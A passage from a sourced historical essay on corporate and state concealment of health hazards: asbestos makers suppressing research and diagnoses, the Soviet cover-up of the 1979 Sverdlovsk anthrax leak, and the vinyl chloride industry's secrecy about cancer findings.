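Sumner Simpson was president of Raybestos-Manhattan, another of the biggest makers. In 1935 the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked his permission to run an article on asbestosis. She reminded him that the magazine had always respected his requests, made "for certain obvious reasons", to publish nothing on the subject. Five days later, Simpson wrote to Brown that the magazine had been "very decent" about not running British articles on the disease. "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are," he added. Brown agreed that "our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive a minimum of publicity."

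These letters are good evidence that two executives chose to keep the subject quiet, because they wrote privately, at the time and in plain words. They are weaker evidence of a hidden finding, since the articles that the magazine left out had already appeared in Britain. The magazine, *Asbestos*, had also described asbestosis itself in March 1930, among advertisements from asbestos companies. The omission still mattered because the managers of small asbestos firms, who decided whether to install a fan, were much more likely to read a trade magazine than *The Lancet*.

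Simpson soon had evidence of the disease from his own workers as well as from British doctors. *Early Compensation Claims Filed Against Raybestos-Manhattan/Raymark*, a court exhibit, lists twenty claims from his company's workers between 1933 and 1939. Almost all were for asbestosis, and fourteen came in 1939.

### The Saranac contract and Gardner's mice

In November 1936 Simpson proposed that six asbestos firms pay for animal research at the Saranac Laboratory in upstate New York. Its director, Leroy Gardner, was the leading American authority on what dust does to animals' lungs. Simpson acknowledged in a letter to another company president that asbestos fibers "can, and do, get into the lungs" and might scar them. The firms could decide after seeing the findings "whether we wish any publication or not". Simpson favored informing doctors, as long as the information was "of the right type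 and would not injure our companies".

The companies signed a contract on November 20, according to *Asbestos*, a podcast by a law firm that represents victims. It lists nine signatories and a price of about $5,000 a year. The contract gave the sponsors ownership of the results and barred Gardner from publishing without their permission. The podcast is a partisan source, but a letter from one of the sponsors confirms that they controlled the results. Keasbey & Mattison (1948), a Pennsylvania manufacturer, reminded Brown that a report from Saranac was confidential and "the property of those who advanced the funds".

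In one experiment, Gardner had mice breathe chrysotile, the most common type of asbestos, for one to two years. In 1943 he told Johns-Manville that 9 of 11 mice had developed tumors, which he estimated was about six times the usual rate for such mice in his laboratory.

Fifty years later, scientists still disagreed about what Gardner had found. The epidemiologist Philip Enterline argued that the tumors were adenomas, benign growths that mice often develop without any exposure to asbestos. Schepers (1995), in *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries*, replied that most were malignant and printed Gardner's handwritten notes as evidence. Schepers, who had directed the laboratory in the 1950s, claims more than the notes support. Gardner described one unmistakable cancer, which had spread from the lung to the liver and spleen. Two other mice had growths that sound malignant, though he put a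 question mark beside one of them, and he called a fourth case debatable. His descriptions of the other five tumors suggest they were benign. Nobody can settle the matter now, because the slides disappeared.

Gardner may have thought the result, which came from eleven animals, too weak to publish. According to the podcast, he suggested to Brown in February 1943 that his report leave out the cancer. He also applied to the National Cancer Institute for money to repeat the work with cancer-resistant mice and a proper control group, which the first experiment had lacked. But he was unhappy with the sponsors' control over his other work. Harriet Hardy, an occupational health specialist at Harvard, visited him shortly before he died in 1946, and he showed her cats whose lungs asbestos had scarred. She told Richards that Gardner was "very much distressed" because Johns-Manville wouldn't let him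 publish.

After Gardner's death the sponsors decided what to do with his results. The pathologist Kenneth Lynch, who had reported one of the first American cases of lung cancer with asbestosis, read Gardner's manuscript and recommended publishing it unchanged. In October 1948 Brown instead sent the sponsors a new version from the laboratory, with his own comments. Keasbey & Mattison replied that it fully agreed with Brown, that the experiments on tumors were "inconclusive", and that the entire paragraph headed "Neoplasm" (tumor) "should be deleted". The company also accepted an invitation to lunch in Johns-Manville's board room on November 11 and promised to bring the report. In 1951 the laboratory published an account of Gardner's asbestos research without mentioning the mouse tumors.

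"Inconclusive" was a fair description of results from eleven mice without controls, but the sponsors soon had better data. From 1951 the laboratory ran the study Gardner had designed. It kept 179 cancer-resistant mice in air with 5 million particles of chrysotile per cubic foot, the limit then recommended for workers, and 181 others in clean air. After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice had tumors, compared with 5.5% of the others. Chance could easily explain that difference, but by the time all the mice had died, the exposed group's tumor risk was 5.7 times that of the control group. Schepers says he passed these statistics to the sponsors and urged his predecessor, Arthur Vorwald, to publish them. Vorwald, who had served the industry as an expert witness for decades, never did. He had also taken the slides with him, so Schepers couldn't check what kinds of tumors the mice had.

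There was also evidence from people. Schepers first came to Saranac in 1949 as a visiting researcher, to find out for the South African government if chrysotile caused cancer. He then went to Quebec, where two company doctors told him they knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 asbestos workers and didn't think asbestos was to blame. He astonished them by mentioning eleven more cases, two of them mesotheliomas, which he had found in a file at Saranac. Ivan Sabourin, the lawyer for the Quebec mine owners' association, had brought the material there himself between 1944 and 1946. Sabourin explained that the doctors dealt only with men still on the payroll, while he collected the cases of men who had retired. Because the cancer takes decades to appear, the lawyer had most of the cases and the doctors didn't see them.

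Schepers also recalled that the laboratory reprimanded him for talking, that the mouse slides were gone when he returned from Quebec, and that Brown flew to South Africa to try to retrieve his report. He wrote this more than forty years later, when most of the others were dead, and his word is the only evidence for the conversations. The evidence for the central charge is firmer, because the request for the deletion is in the 1948 letter and the tumors are missing from the 1951 paper.

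### Not telling the men who were ill

Kenneth Smith, one of the two doctors Schepers met in Quebec, ran Johns-Manville's medical department in Canada. In 1949 he reported to the company on a survey of its workers. Some had asbestosis and did not know it. Smith wrote that the disease was "irreversible and permanent" and that the company would eventually pay each of these men compensation. But he advised that a man "should not be told of his condition" until he was disabled, so that he could "live and work in peace" and the company could "benefit by his many years of experience".

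Smith's report shows that he had connected the men's illness to the dust, because he named the disease, knew it would get worse and recommended not telling them. With the Bethlehem bricklayers, it was impossible to tell whether the company's doctors had made that connection. Smith's concern for the men's peace of mind may have been sincere, since doctors of his time often kept bad news from patients and he had no cure to offer. But a man who knew he had the disease could have asked for a less dusty job, and studies since 1930 had found more disease in people who had breathed more dust.

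Withholding diagnoses from workers became company policy at Johns-Manville. Wilbur Ruff, another former company official, said under oath in 1978 that until 1971 the company did not tell workers when their two-yearly physical examinations showed asbestosis or lung cancer. A man whose X-ray showed scarring in 1949 could have waited 22 years for the company to tell him, whereas most of the disclosure delays at the leaded gasoline plants lasted months.

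The most damning quotation about this policy is among the least reliable. Charles Roemer, who had worked for a smaller manufacturer, Unarco, testified about a meeting in the early 1940s with Vandiver Brown and his brother Lewis, the president of Johns-Manville. Roemer said that one of the Browns called Unarco's managers fools for telling employees they had asbestosis. Roemer asked whether Brown would let them work until they dropped dead. Baron & Budd, a law firm for asbestos victims, quotes the answer as Roemer remembered it: "Yes. We save a lot of money that way." Roemer was recalling one remark after some forty years and didn't say which brother had made it. His account fits Smith's report, but Smith was writing at the time.

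The companies were just as slow to warn people who used their products. Smith testified in 1976 that Johns-Manville's medical staff had proposed caution labels for insulation in 1951 or 1952. The labels did not appear until 1964. According to the Multinational Monitor (1987), Smith explained that a label would have had "serious financial implications" if it "would cut out sales". He also testified that executives had told him they knew they were "producing disease" in their own employees, and he had no doubt that some customers' workers were getting ill too. He admitted publishing scientific papers that contradicted his private warnings.

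In 1963 the Philip Carey Company hired a medical consultant, who reported that the industry had recognized the link between asbestos and cancer but "chose to ignore and deny" it. He recommended warning labels and predicted lawsuits if the company didn't add them. The company ended his contract and never added the labels.

### How it came out

Asbestos makers lost control of the research when a scientist studied men who did not work for them. Irving Selikoff, a physician at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, used the membership records of the insulation workers' union, so he needed nothing from the companies. He and his colleagues traced what had happened by the end of 1962 to 632 men who had joined the trade before 1943, and compared the number of deaths with the number expected among American men of the same ages.

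The results, published in 1964, showed that cancers of the lung and its lining had killed 45 of the men, when six or seven such deaths would have been expected. Four had died of mesothelioma and twelve of asbestosis. Selikoff's team also examined living insulation workers and found asbestosis in around 80% of those who had spent twenty or thirty years in the trade. At the same conference, British researchers presented a comparison of 76 people who had died of mesothelioma with patients who had died of other causes. Those with mesothelioma were much more likely to have worked with asbestos, lived with an asbestos worker or lived near an asbestos factory.

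The big manufacturers later claimed that they had learned of the danger only from Selikoff's 1964 study. Lawsuits tested that claim, because legal discovery gave workers' lawyers access to the companies' files. Workers' compensation laws generally stopped people from suing their own employers, but an insulator could sue the company that had made the insulation. The number of such suits grew from a handful in the early 1970s to more than a thousand by November 1978.

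Simpson's letters were kept in a company safe until 1969 and then by his son until 1974, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Threadgill v. Armstrong World Industries*. Ron Motley, a plaintiffs' lawyer from South Carolina, found a carton of them in New Jersey in 1978. Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019) reports that he gave copies to other lawyers, a reporter and a member of Congress. After losing a case for the family of a dead insulator, he also took them to a South Carolina judge, James Price, who ordered a new trial. Price thought the letters showed a "conscious effort" to play down the danger, or arguably suppress it, for fear of lawsuits, and that the old compensation claims were "compelling proof" of what the companies had known. Johns-Manville's lawyer denied that the papers showed any effort to withhold information and said that the medical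 files behind some of the claims were incomplete.

The letters became public 43 years after Simpson wrote that less should be said. By 1982 Johns-Manville, by then renamed Manville, faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more. Although still solvent, it filed for bankruptcy that August, which halted the suits. It emerged in 1988 after setting up a trust to pay victims.

### Suppression, or the standards of the day?

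Historians disagree about how to judge the asbestos manufacturers. Castleman and Geoffrey Tweedale, a British business historian, argue that the companies deliberately hid the danger from their workers. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* (2014) finds that the public learned of the hazard several decades after the industry did, and attributes much of the delay to Metropolitan Life and the manufacturers. Peter Bartrip, another British historian, and the industry's experts reply that the open literature described the hazard, and that employers should be judged by what was known and normal at the time.

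Both sides can cite Castleman's own bibliography, which lists 60 publications on asbestosis by 1932. With that many in print, a manufacturer could hardly plead ignorance, but it also could not have kept the disease secret. Motley told Richards that until 1978 his side had argued about what the industry should have known, and that the letters let it argue about what the industry knew and did.

Bartrip's case is strongest for the early years in Britain. He wrote in reply to a critic that, before the mid-1920s, very little suggested that British asbestos workers were ill or that their employers were behaving irresponsibly. Inspectors had given a few warnings by then, but nobody had surveyed the workers. The lack of early evidence can't excuse Simpson and Brown, who wrote five years after Merewether and Price reported and were discussing how to keep British findings out of an American magazine.

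The open-literature argument partly holds for cancer too. German researchers produced lung tumors in mice with chrysotile, and in 1943 the German government made lung cancer compensable in people with asbestosis, as *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* recounts. Gardner reported his mouse results to Johns-Manville that same year. Castleman counts more than 80 publications that mentioned the lung cancer hazard by 1950. A diligent doctor could therefore have suspected the link without Saranac, but would not have had proof. The British epidemiologist Richard Doll supplied much stronger evidence in 1955, when he followed 113 men with at least twenty years' exposure and found 11 deaths from lung cancer where 0.8 would have been normal. In the twelve years between Gardner's report and Doll's, a warning from the scientist American industry trusted most might have persuaded people who ignored German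 journals.

The makers' treatment of their own workers is harder to defend by the standards of the day. In 1930, Merewether and Price had recommended informing workers. If Roemer remembered correctly, Unarco was telling its men in the early 1940s, and Johns-Manville's own doctors wanted warning labels ten years later.

Secrecy still can't explain all the deaths. Britain published its survey in 1930, regulated asbestos dust from 1931 and set up a medical board to examine workers. Yet *Protecting the Workers* (Tweedale and Hansen, 1998) puts British deaths from asbestos diseases at about 3,000 a year in the 1990s and rising. Some British companies were secretive too, and Tweedale found in the files of Turner & Newall, the largest of them, that it had resisted both regulation and compensation. But British officials had known since 1930 that the dust disabled and killed people, and the industry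 kept growing for decades.

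## Sverdlovsk: a false cause backed by state secrecy

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and never withdrew that explanation. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took the patients' hospital records. The asbestos companies had kept Gardner's finding of tumors in mice from being published, but they had no such power over hospitals.

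Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg again, was a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals, about 1,400 km east of Moscow, and was mostly closed to foreigners. The laboratory stood on a base called Compound 19 in the south of the city. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of grazing animals, and its spores can survive in soil for decades. People usually catch it through the skin and occasionally by eating infected meat. The deadliest form comes from breathing in spores, and it does not spread from person to person.

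Sverdlovsk is a poor example of in-house harm because most known victims lived or worked downwind of the base and had no connection with the laboratory. The Soviet military was hiding an accident it had caused more than a hazard first seen in its staff. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, however, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) place six victims at Compound 19, five of them residents and one an employee who lived elsewhere. At least five more lived next door at Compound 32, an ordinary army base, and another five were reservists who had been taking classes there. About 15,000 people lived on the two bases.

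The scientists and technicians who handled anthrax had been vaccinated, which would have protected some of them if they breathed the spores. Guillemin (2002), in *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis*, reports that one employee of the base, Compound 19, fell ill on April 7 and died on April 9, a week after the leak. The research team did not interview residents inside Compound 19, so the figure of six cases there depends on a government list and on what military officials told Guillemin.

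### How the meat story was built

The first patients fell ill on April 4. By the weekend of April 7 and 8, the sudden deaths of apparently healthy people had alarmed hospital doctors, who feared a contagious disease. Some staff refused to come to work. On April 10, the pathologist Faina Abramova found bleeding around a victim's brain that doctors call a "cardinal's cap", a sign of anthrax. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax the next day. By then, at least 21 people had died.

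The city mounted a large, well-organized response. Medical teams went from door to door, fire brigades washed buildings and trees, and police shot stray dogs. Posters and newspapers warned people against uninspected meat, which officials confiscated at roadblocks and burned. Most of the people doing this work probably believed the warnings.

Reports of the outbreak reached the West through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. In March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet news agency TASS replied with an article headed "A Germ of Lying", and in June it said the disease had broken out naturally among livestock and spread to people through careless butchering. Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals published articles supporting this account that year.

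Soviet doctors gave a much fuller version in August 1986 to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons since the 1960s. He recorded it in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986). In their account, a wet summer had left animal fodder short, so the authorities let private owners buy a feed made partly from slaughterhouse waste. One plant had sterilized a 29-ton batch badly, kept no record of the pressure, and moved raw and finished material in the same wheelbarrows. Animals that ate the feed caught anthrax, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat. The doctors counted 96 human cases and 64 deaths, and attributed every death to gut infection.

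Parts of this story were true. Anthrax was common in the region, which had recorded 156 animal outbreaks in thirty years, and sheep south of the city did die of it that April. The story also allowed blame to fall on a feed plant, private meat sellers and lax veterinarians. But some details were inconsistent. The doctors said that a ceramics factory where many victims worked had received infected meat on April 8, but by their own daily figures, 22 patients had reached hospital before then.

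They also told Meselson that there had been no cases among military personnel, which was false. Vladimir Nikiforov, who had supervised the patients' treatment, showed him 14 autopsy photographs of bleeding intestines and said the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged. In April 1988 Nikiforov and Pyotr Burgasov, the former deputy health minister who had run the public health response, presented the case and examples of the autopsy data to scientists in the United States.

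Durant (2020) writes in *Accident at Compound 19* that Burgasov had belonged to the Soviet biological weapons program since 1950 and led the committee that drew up the official account, which would make him a poor choice of witness. Durant also writes that in December 1990 the Soviet government ordered all documents about the outbreak destroyed.

The Soviet state was hiding a banned weapons program. In 1972 it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or stockpiling biological agents for offensive use. It then built what *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) calls the largest biological warfare establishment in the world. Ken Alibek was second in command of Biopreparat, the agency at the center of the program, before he moved to the United States in 1992. A leak of airborne anthrax would have drawn attention to the program, while a few tons of bad feed would only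 have embarrassed the state. Unlike Standard Oil or Johns-Manville, the Soviet military faced no independent newspapers at home and no lawyers who could demand its files.

The secrecy also kept other parts of the government ignorant. Meselson said in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that a Soviet diplomat once asked him for the coordinates of the Sverdlovsk laboratory. The diplomat had to report them to the United Nations, but his defense ministry wouldn't supply them, so Meselson got them for him. Meselson thinks the lie began with the people at Compound 19, who had good reason not to tell Moscow what they had done.

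Senior leaders did learn the truth, if Boris Yeltsin's account is accurate. Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, later said that KGB head Yuri Andropov had telephoned the defense minister and ordered him to scrap the production facilities. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, add that the minister visited Sverdlovsk and that the military moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan. Both events fit Yeltsin's account, though his word is weaker evidence than a document from 1979 would be.

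### Why Meselson found it plausible

The CIA had asked Meselson to examine the evidence in 1980. He noticed that four villages named in a Soviet veterinary article lay in a straight line, but thought a highway might explain it. The length of the outbreak made contaminated meat seem the more likely cause. According to textbooks, people fell ill within about a week of breathing in anthrax, yet new cases had appeared for six weeks. A cloud of spores would have blown away in hours, but people could keep meat in a refrigerator. An American physicist living in the city had noticed nothing unusual, although by the Soviet doctors' account he arrived only in mid-April.

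Meselson also had reason to distrust his own government. *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity* (Wade, 1994) recounts how he had discredited an American charge that Soviet-backed forces were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia; the samples turned out to be bee droppings.

In 1988 Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. He now recalls having had "no great belief" either way, but his statements at the time favored the meat explanation. He also kept saying that someone independent had to go to Sverdlovsk, and kept asking to be let in.

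Many other American scientists accepted the Soviet presentation. They were judging case counts and photographs that Soviet officials had chosen, and could check little more than whether the account was consistent with itself and with the textbooks. US intelligence analysts distrusted the officials and were right about the source of the outbreak. They were probably wrong in some of their other claims, such as that there had been an explosion at the base and a second wave of deaths from infected meat.

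### How the 1994 study traced the leak

Meselson finally took a team to the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and returned in August 1993. His wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, directed the interviews with victims' families.

**Finding the victims.** Most hospital records were gone, so the team started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate families. They compared it with gravestones, surviving hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They interviewed relatives or friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families. They dropped three names because preserved tissue didn't support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man. This left 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

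Home addresses were confusing because about a third of the dead had lived outside the affected district. Guillemin therefore asked where each person had been during the day in the first week of April. The team knew both the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients (not the same 66 as the dead). They mapped most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on vacation at home. This placed 57 patients in a narrow strip about 4 km long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked elsewhere but lived in the strip. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that might have taken them there, including a truck driver.

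**Dating the exposure.** The five reservists did not live or regularly work in the area. Their classes at Compound 32 began at 8:30 on Monday, April 2, and they went home every evening. If they caught anthrax there, they must have inhaled it during the day that week.

The team checked the wind using readings that the city's airport had taken every three hours. Between the reservists' arrival and the first illness on April 4, the wind blew along the strip only on April 2, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. It came from that direction in fewer than 2% of readings during the rest of the month.

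Livestock had died in six villages, all on the same line extended into the countryside. The farthest, Abramovo, was 50 km from Compound 19, and the first two sheep there died on April 5. Meselson's straight line of villages was a clue after all, and it came from what Soviet veterinarians had published.

A Russian official objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused many more cases close to the base than farther away. The team answered with a standard model of how a cloud spreads. Between 300 meters and 3 km from the source, the dose along the cloud's center falls by a factor of 40. But the cloud also widens and reaches more people, so the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of four. In addition, nobody knew exactly where people on the bases had been.

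Together, the map, the dates and the wind make a very strong case for a leak. Contaminated meat might have caused a cluster of cases in one district, but it can't explain why the reservists fell ill, or why the cases in sheep and people fell along one line, parallel to the wind on a single day. The outbreak's six-week length no longer counted against a leak, because experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before causing disease.

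### The hidden tissue and the strain

Abramova had hidden her notes and tissue samples from the KGB. She and her colleague Lev Grinberg re-examined them with a Moscow doctor and an American pathologist. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) summarizes what they found in 42 victims. Lymph nodes in the chest had bled in all 42, but those around the gut had bled in only nine, which pointed to infection through the lungs. The gut itself had bled in 39, mostly or entirely because bacteria had reached it through the blood. Nikiforov's photographs of damaged intestines could therefore have been genuine.

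Genetic tests on the tissue are weaker evidence of the source. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* finds the strain consistent with reports that the Soviet military used strain 836, which came from a rodent caught in the 1950s. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed the strain's genome from two victims' tissue. It was closely related to a Russian vaccine strain and showed no sign of genetic engineering. An unmodified natural strain could have come from an infected sheep or a weapon, so these results can't identify the source without the map.

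### How many died, and what went wrong in the building

The figure of 66 is a minimum. The National Interest's *Forget Coronavirus for a Sec* reports that Alibek was told of about 105 deaths, and *The sepsis model* cites an analysis suggesting 100 deaths among 250 cases. Early Western estimates reached as high as 2,000.

Guillemin gives good reasons to doubt that hundreds died. If they had, Abramova's hidden notes would have shown more cases, and the part of the cemetery set aside for victims held only about 60 graves. The government's promise of pensions in 1992 gave families a reason to come forward, but by 1993 only four more had. Guillemin's team also searched the affected district repeatedly for missing cases. These checks are less able to rule out a few dozen unrecorded deaths, particularly inside Compound 19, but nobody has named the additional victims included in the higher totals.

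The popular explanation for the leak is that someone removed an air filter and failed to replace it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) presents this as fact and says one clogged filter was missing for several hours. Durant writes that workers restarted production before replacing two filters, and dates the release to the afternoon. A retired general told the newspaper *Izvestiya* in 1991 that, according to the KGB, someone had started work early in the morning without turning the filters on. All these versions come from a few insiders, some of whom were repeating what others had told them. Guillemin calls the missing filter "one likely theory", and Meselson says he doesn't know whether it is true.

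The size of the leak is also in dispute. Meselson's team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram escaped, depending on which monkey experiments they used to judge how many spores it takes to kill a person. US intelligence had estimated up to 10 kg, and one veteran of the American weapons program said he and other experts "hooted" at the team's figure. The dispute matters because the treaty allows defensive research, and a gram could have come from a large experiment, though it could also have come from a factory that made anthrax by the ton.

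### What the false cause cost patients

The military may not have realized at first that anything had escaped. But once the city's laboratory confirmed anthrax on April 11, anyone who knew what Compound 19 worked with had strong grounds to suspect a leak, so the delay in detecting it was probably little more than a week. More than forty of the victims died after April 11.

Because the disease could take weeks to develop, antibiotics might have saved many people who had breathed in spores but weren't yet ill. Health workers gave preventive antibiotics only to the households of known victims. A victim's wife who lived on the far side of the city and had never been near the cloud got the drug, but the men who had worked beside him did not. About 7,000 people lived in the exposed neighborhood between Compound 32 and the ceramics factory. The authorities offered vaccine to 59,000 people, so they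 could surely have reached everyone in that neighborhood.

The vaccine often caused ulcers and flu-like symptoms, and it is unclear whether vaccination helps after someone has inhaled spores. At least two vaccinated people died. Another 17 victims died without going to hospital, even though the public health campaign had begun. Guillemin thinks they probably dismissed their early symptoms. A man with a fever who had eaten no market meat had little reason to suspect anthrax. Nobody can say how many lives the truth would have saved, but the meat story led doctors and patients to focus on the wrong risk.

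### Yeltsin's admission

In February 1992, thirteen years after the outbreak, Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, privately told President George H. W. Bush that it had come from an accident at a biological weapons installation. That May he told a Russian newspaper that the KGB had admitted "that our military development was the cause". Asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he said nobody had asked him.

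Yeltsin's own officials went on denying it. General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior officer in the defense ministry's biological section, claimed in 1998 that nobody on the base had fallen ill. He said he had tested three explanations by computer and that sabotage, meant to discredit the laboratory, had scored highest. By 2001 the families had apparently still not received the higher pensions Yeltsin had promised them. Under Vladimir Putin, according to Durant, Russia has denied that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive biological weapons program. It has also gone back to blaming infected meat or, alternatively, sabotage by the CIA.

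## Vinyl chloride: findings withheld by an industry, deaths reported by one firm

In January 1974 B.F. Goodrich, an American tire and chemical company, told the US government that three of its workers had died of a very rare liver cancer. It reported the deaths about five weeks after the last one, whereas thirteen years passed before Yeltsin admitted what had happened at Sverdlovsk. Goodrich suspected that the cause was vinyl chloride, a chemical it had used for decades. Ten years earlier it had found a different disease among workers who handled vinyl chloride, and had told its doctors not to discuss it. The same doctor noticed both diseases. Because the company, the chemical and the doctor were the same but the company's conduct changed, this case is a good test of the explanations for silence in the other three.

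Vinyl chloride is a gas. Factories mix it with water and a catalyst in a large tank, called a reactor or kettle, where its molecules link into polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic in pipes, flooring and food packaging. In *Vinyl chloride*, Soffritti, Sass and colleagues put world output at about 7 million tonnes in 1971. Plastic stuck to the inside of the tanks, and firms lowered men in to chip it off. Firms also used the gas as a propellant in hair spray and other aerosols.

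From 1954 the industry's trade body, the Manufacturing Chemists Association, recommended keeping vinyl chloride below 500 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. In 1959 a Dow toxicologist, V. K. Rowe, warned Goodrich that this level would cause "rather appreciable injury" to people who breathed it all day. He asked Goodrich to keep his opinion confidential but to use it in its own plants. Dow published its animal data in 1961 and recommended 50 ppm. A Yale researcher disputed the findings, and the private body of hygienists that set the usual limits kept its limit at 500 ppm. The federal limit was still 500 ppm at the start of 1974.

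### The disease in the reactor cleaners' hands

In 1964 John Creech, a physician who examined workers for Goodrich, followed up one man's complaint of tender fingers and found four men with acroosteolysis, in which the bone at the fingertips wastes away. All four worked in the same part of the plant. Goodrich's medical director asked a doctor at another plant to find out "as quietly as possible" whether that plant had cases, and added, "We do not wish to have this discussed at all." Goodrich asked Robert Kehoe of the Kettering Laboratory, Ethyl's former medical director, to investigate. Kehoe called the disease "entirely new", although other doctors had described it in PVC workers the year before.

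The companies told one another much more than they told their workers. Solvay, a Belgian producer, told other makers about its cases. In June 1966, company medical staff heard at a private meeting that 1% of PVC plant workers and 6% of tank cleaners had the disease. A Goodrich vice president tried and failed to "discourage or edit" a Solvay doctor's paper about the disease. A 1965 Monsanto memo recommended "quietly" reviewing workers' medical records, according to the federal appeals ruling in *Taylor v. The American Chemistry Council* (Lipez, 2009).

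Goodrich's researchers reported 31 cases in a medical journal in 1967. Gerald Markowitz, co-author with David Rosner of the best-known history of the affair, *Deceit and Denial* (2002), told PBS that the industry took two years to make the disease public. It took about three years counting from Creech's first cases.

Creech later testified that the first draft he saw of the paper named vinyl chloride as the cause, but the published version did not. In 1969 University of Michigan researchers, working for the trade association, advised enough ventilation to keep the gas below 50 ppm. The association's health committee voted seven to three to reject the report as written. It accepted a version in which the cause was "unknown" and 50 ppm was only a sign of good ventilation. There was some genuine doubt about the cause, since the disease seemed to affect men who scraped the tanks by hand but not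 those who only worked near the gas. But the researchers' final paper, published in 1971, also dropped their view that 500 ppm might not protect workers, a warning that did not depend on knowing the cause.

### Viola's rats and Maltoni's

Solvay had asked an Italian doctor, Pierluigi Viola, to study the bone disease in animals. *Vinyl chloride carcinogenesis* (Duck, 1975) explained that Viola failed to reproduce the disease and found cancer instead. His rats breathed 30,000 ppm of vinyl chloride for four hours a day, five days a week, for a year, and most developed tumors. He announced this at a cancer congress in Houston in May 1970 and published it a year later. At an industry meeting in November 1971, W. E. McCormick of Goodrich said that if others confirmed the work, it could mean "the absolute end of the PVC industry in America". The trade association mentioned the tumors in its revised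 safety sheet of 1972, but assured readers that 500 ppm left a "considerable margin of safety".

Viola's dose was sixty times that limit, so the companies could argue that it had little to do with factory air. Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, made that argument much harder to defend. In July 1971 he began a much larger study, paid for partly by European producers, in which animals breathed between 50 and 10,000 ppm. He briefed American companies in Bologna on January 17, 1973. Ponsor (2007) describes the briefing in *Taylor Ex Rel. Estate of Taylor v. Airco, Inc*, the trial court's decision in the case that Lipez later heard on appeal. Maltoni told the companies that rats had developed tumors at only 250 ppm, half the legal limit for American workers. One of the sixty rats at that level had angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer of the blood vessels, while rats at 50 ppm had no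 tumors.

The Americans were at the briefing because they had promised to keep the research confidential. In a pledge dated October 30, 1972, which PBS later published, companies agreed to hold the European information "strictly in confidence" until the European sponsors allowed its release. When the two sides met in Washington that November, an official of ICI, the British company that collected the signatures, insisted on clearing note paper from the tables before he would discuss the research. Monsanto signed the pledge on December 1.

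In a letter to *Science* on behalf of the trade association, Albert Clark (1975) called this an ordinary arrangement between sponsors and laboratories, meant to hold back data only until a study was complete. Such arrangements are common, but these sponsors' workers could legally breathe twice the dose that had given rats cancer, and Maltoni's experiments would run for ten years.

### What the government heard in July 1973

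In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that researches workplace hazards, publicly requested information about vinyl chloride. The companies had to choose between answering and keeping their pledge of secrecy. In a confidential memo that March, Dow argued for telling the government, but neither of its two reasons concerned the workers. It would be "extremely damaging" to the industry's reputation if someone discovered that the findings had been withheld, and officials who helped design the next tests would have to accept the results. Another 1973 document from the association's files, quoted in The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History*, warned that continued silence could be "construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry". The World Socialist Web Site (2004), summarizing Markowitz and Rosner, describes a plan to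 honor the secrecy agreement while keeping up appearances with the government.

Industry representatives met NIOSH on July 17, 1973. Soffritti and colleagues write that the representatives did not mention the evidence of cancer at 250 ppm. Sass, Castleman and Wallinga (2005), in an earlier article also titled *Vinyl Chloride*, write that they avoided any mention of Maltoni's findings. Best's confidential notes, *Vinyl Chloride Research Program* (1973), contradict both accounts. Best attended for the trade association and recorded that David Duffield of ICI told the officials that the European tests had produced "some tumors" but no firm conclusions. Donald Lassiter of NIOSH then asked about doses, and Duffield gave 250 ppm as the lowest level at which tumors had appeared. Best was writing for the companies, but he wrote within days and had no reason to expect outsiders to read his notes.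 Ponsor also found that NIOSH heard the figure.

But the notes don't mention the liver or angiosarcoma. Clark's explanation was that the type of tumor had no special significance because nobody knew of any human cases. By then, doctors had already diagnosed angiosarcoma in three men from Goodrich's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, though nobody seems to have connected the cases. If NIOSH had known which tumor to look for, it could have asked employers to search their medical records.

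The results weren't completely secret by this time. Maltoni had shown a table of them at a conference in Bologna in April, and Clark pointed out that an official of the US National Cancer Institute had been there and discussed them with him. That official also considered them preliminary. So at least one government scientist knew as much as the companies and also raised no alarm, but unlike them, he did not employ anyone who worked with the gas.

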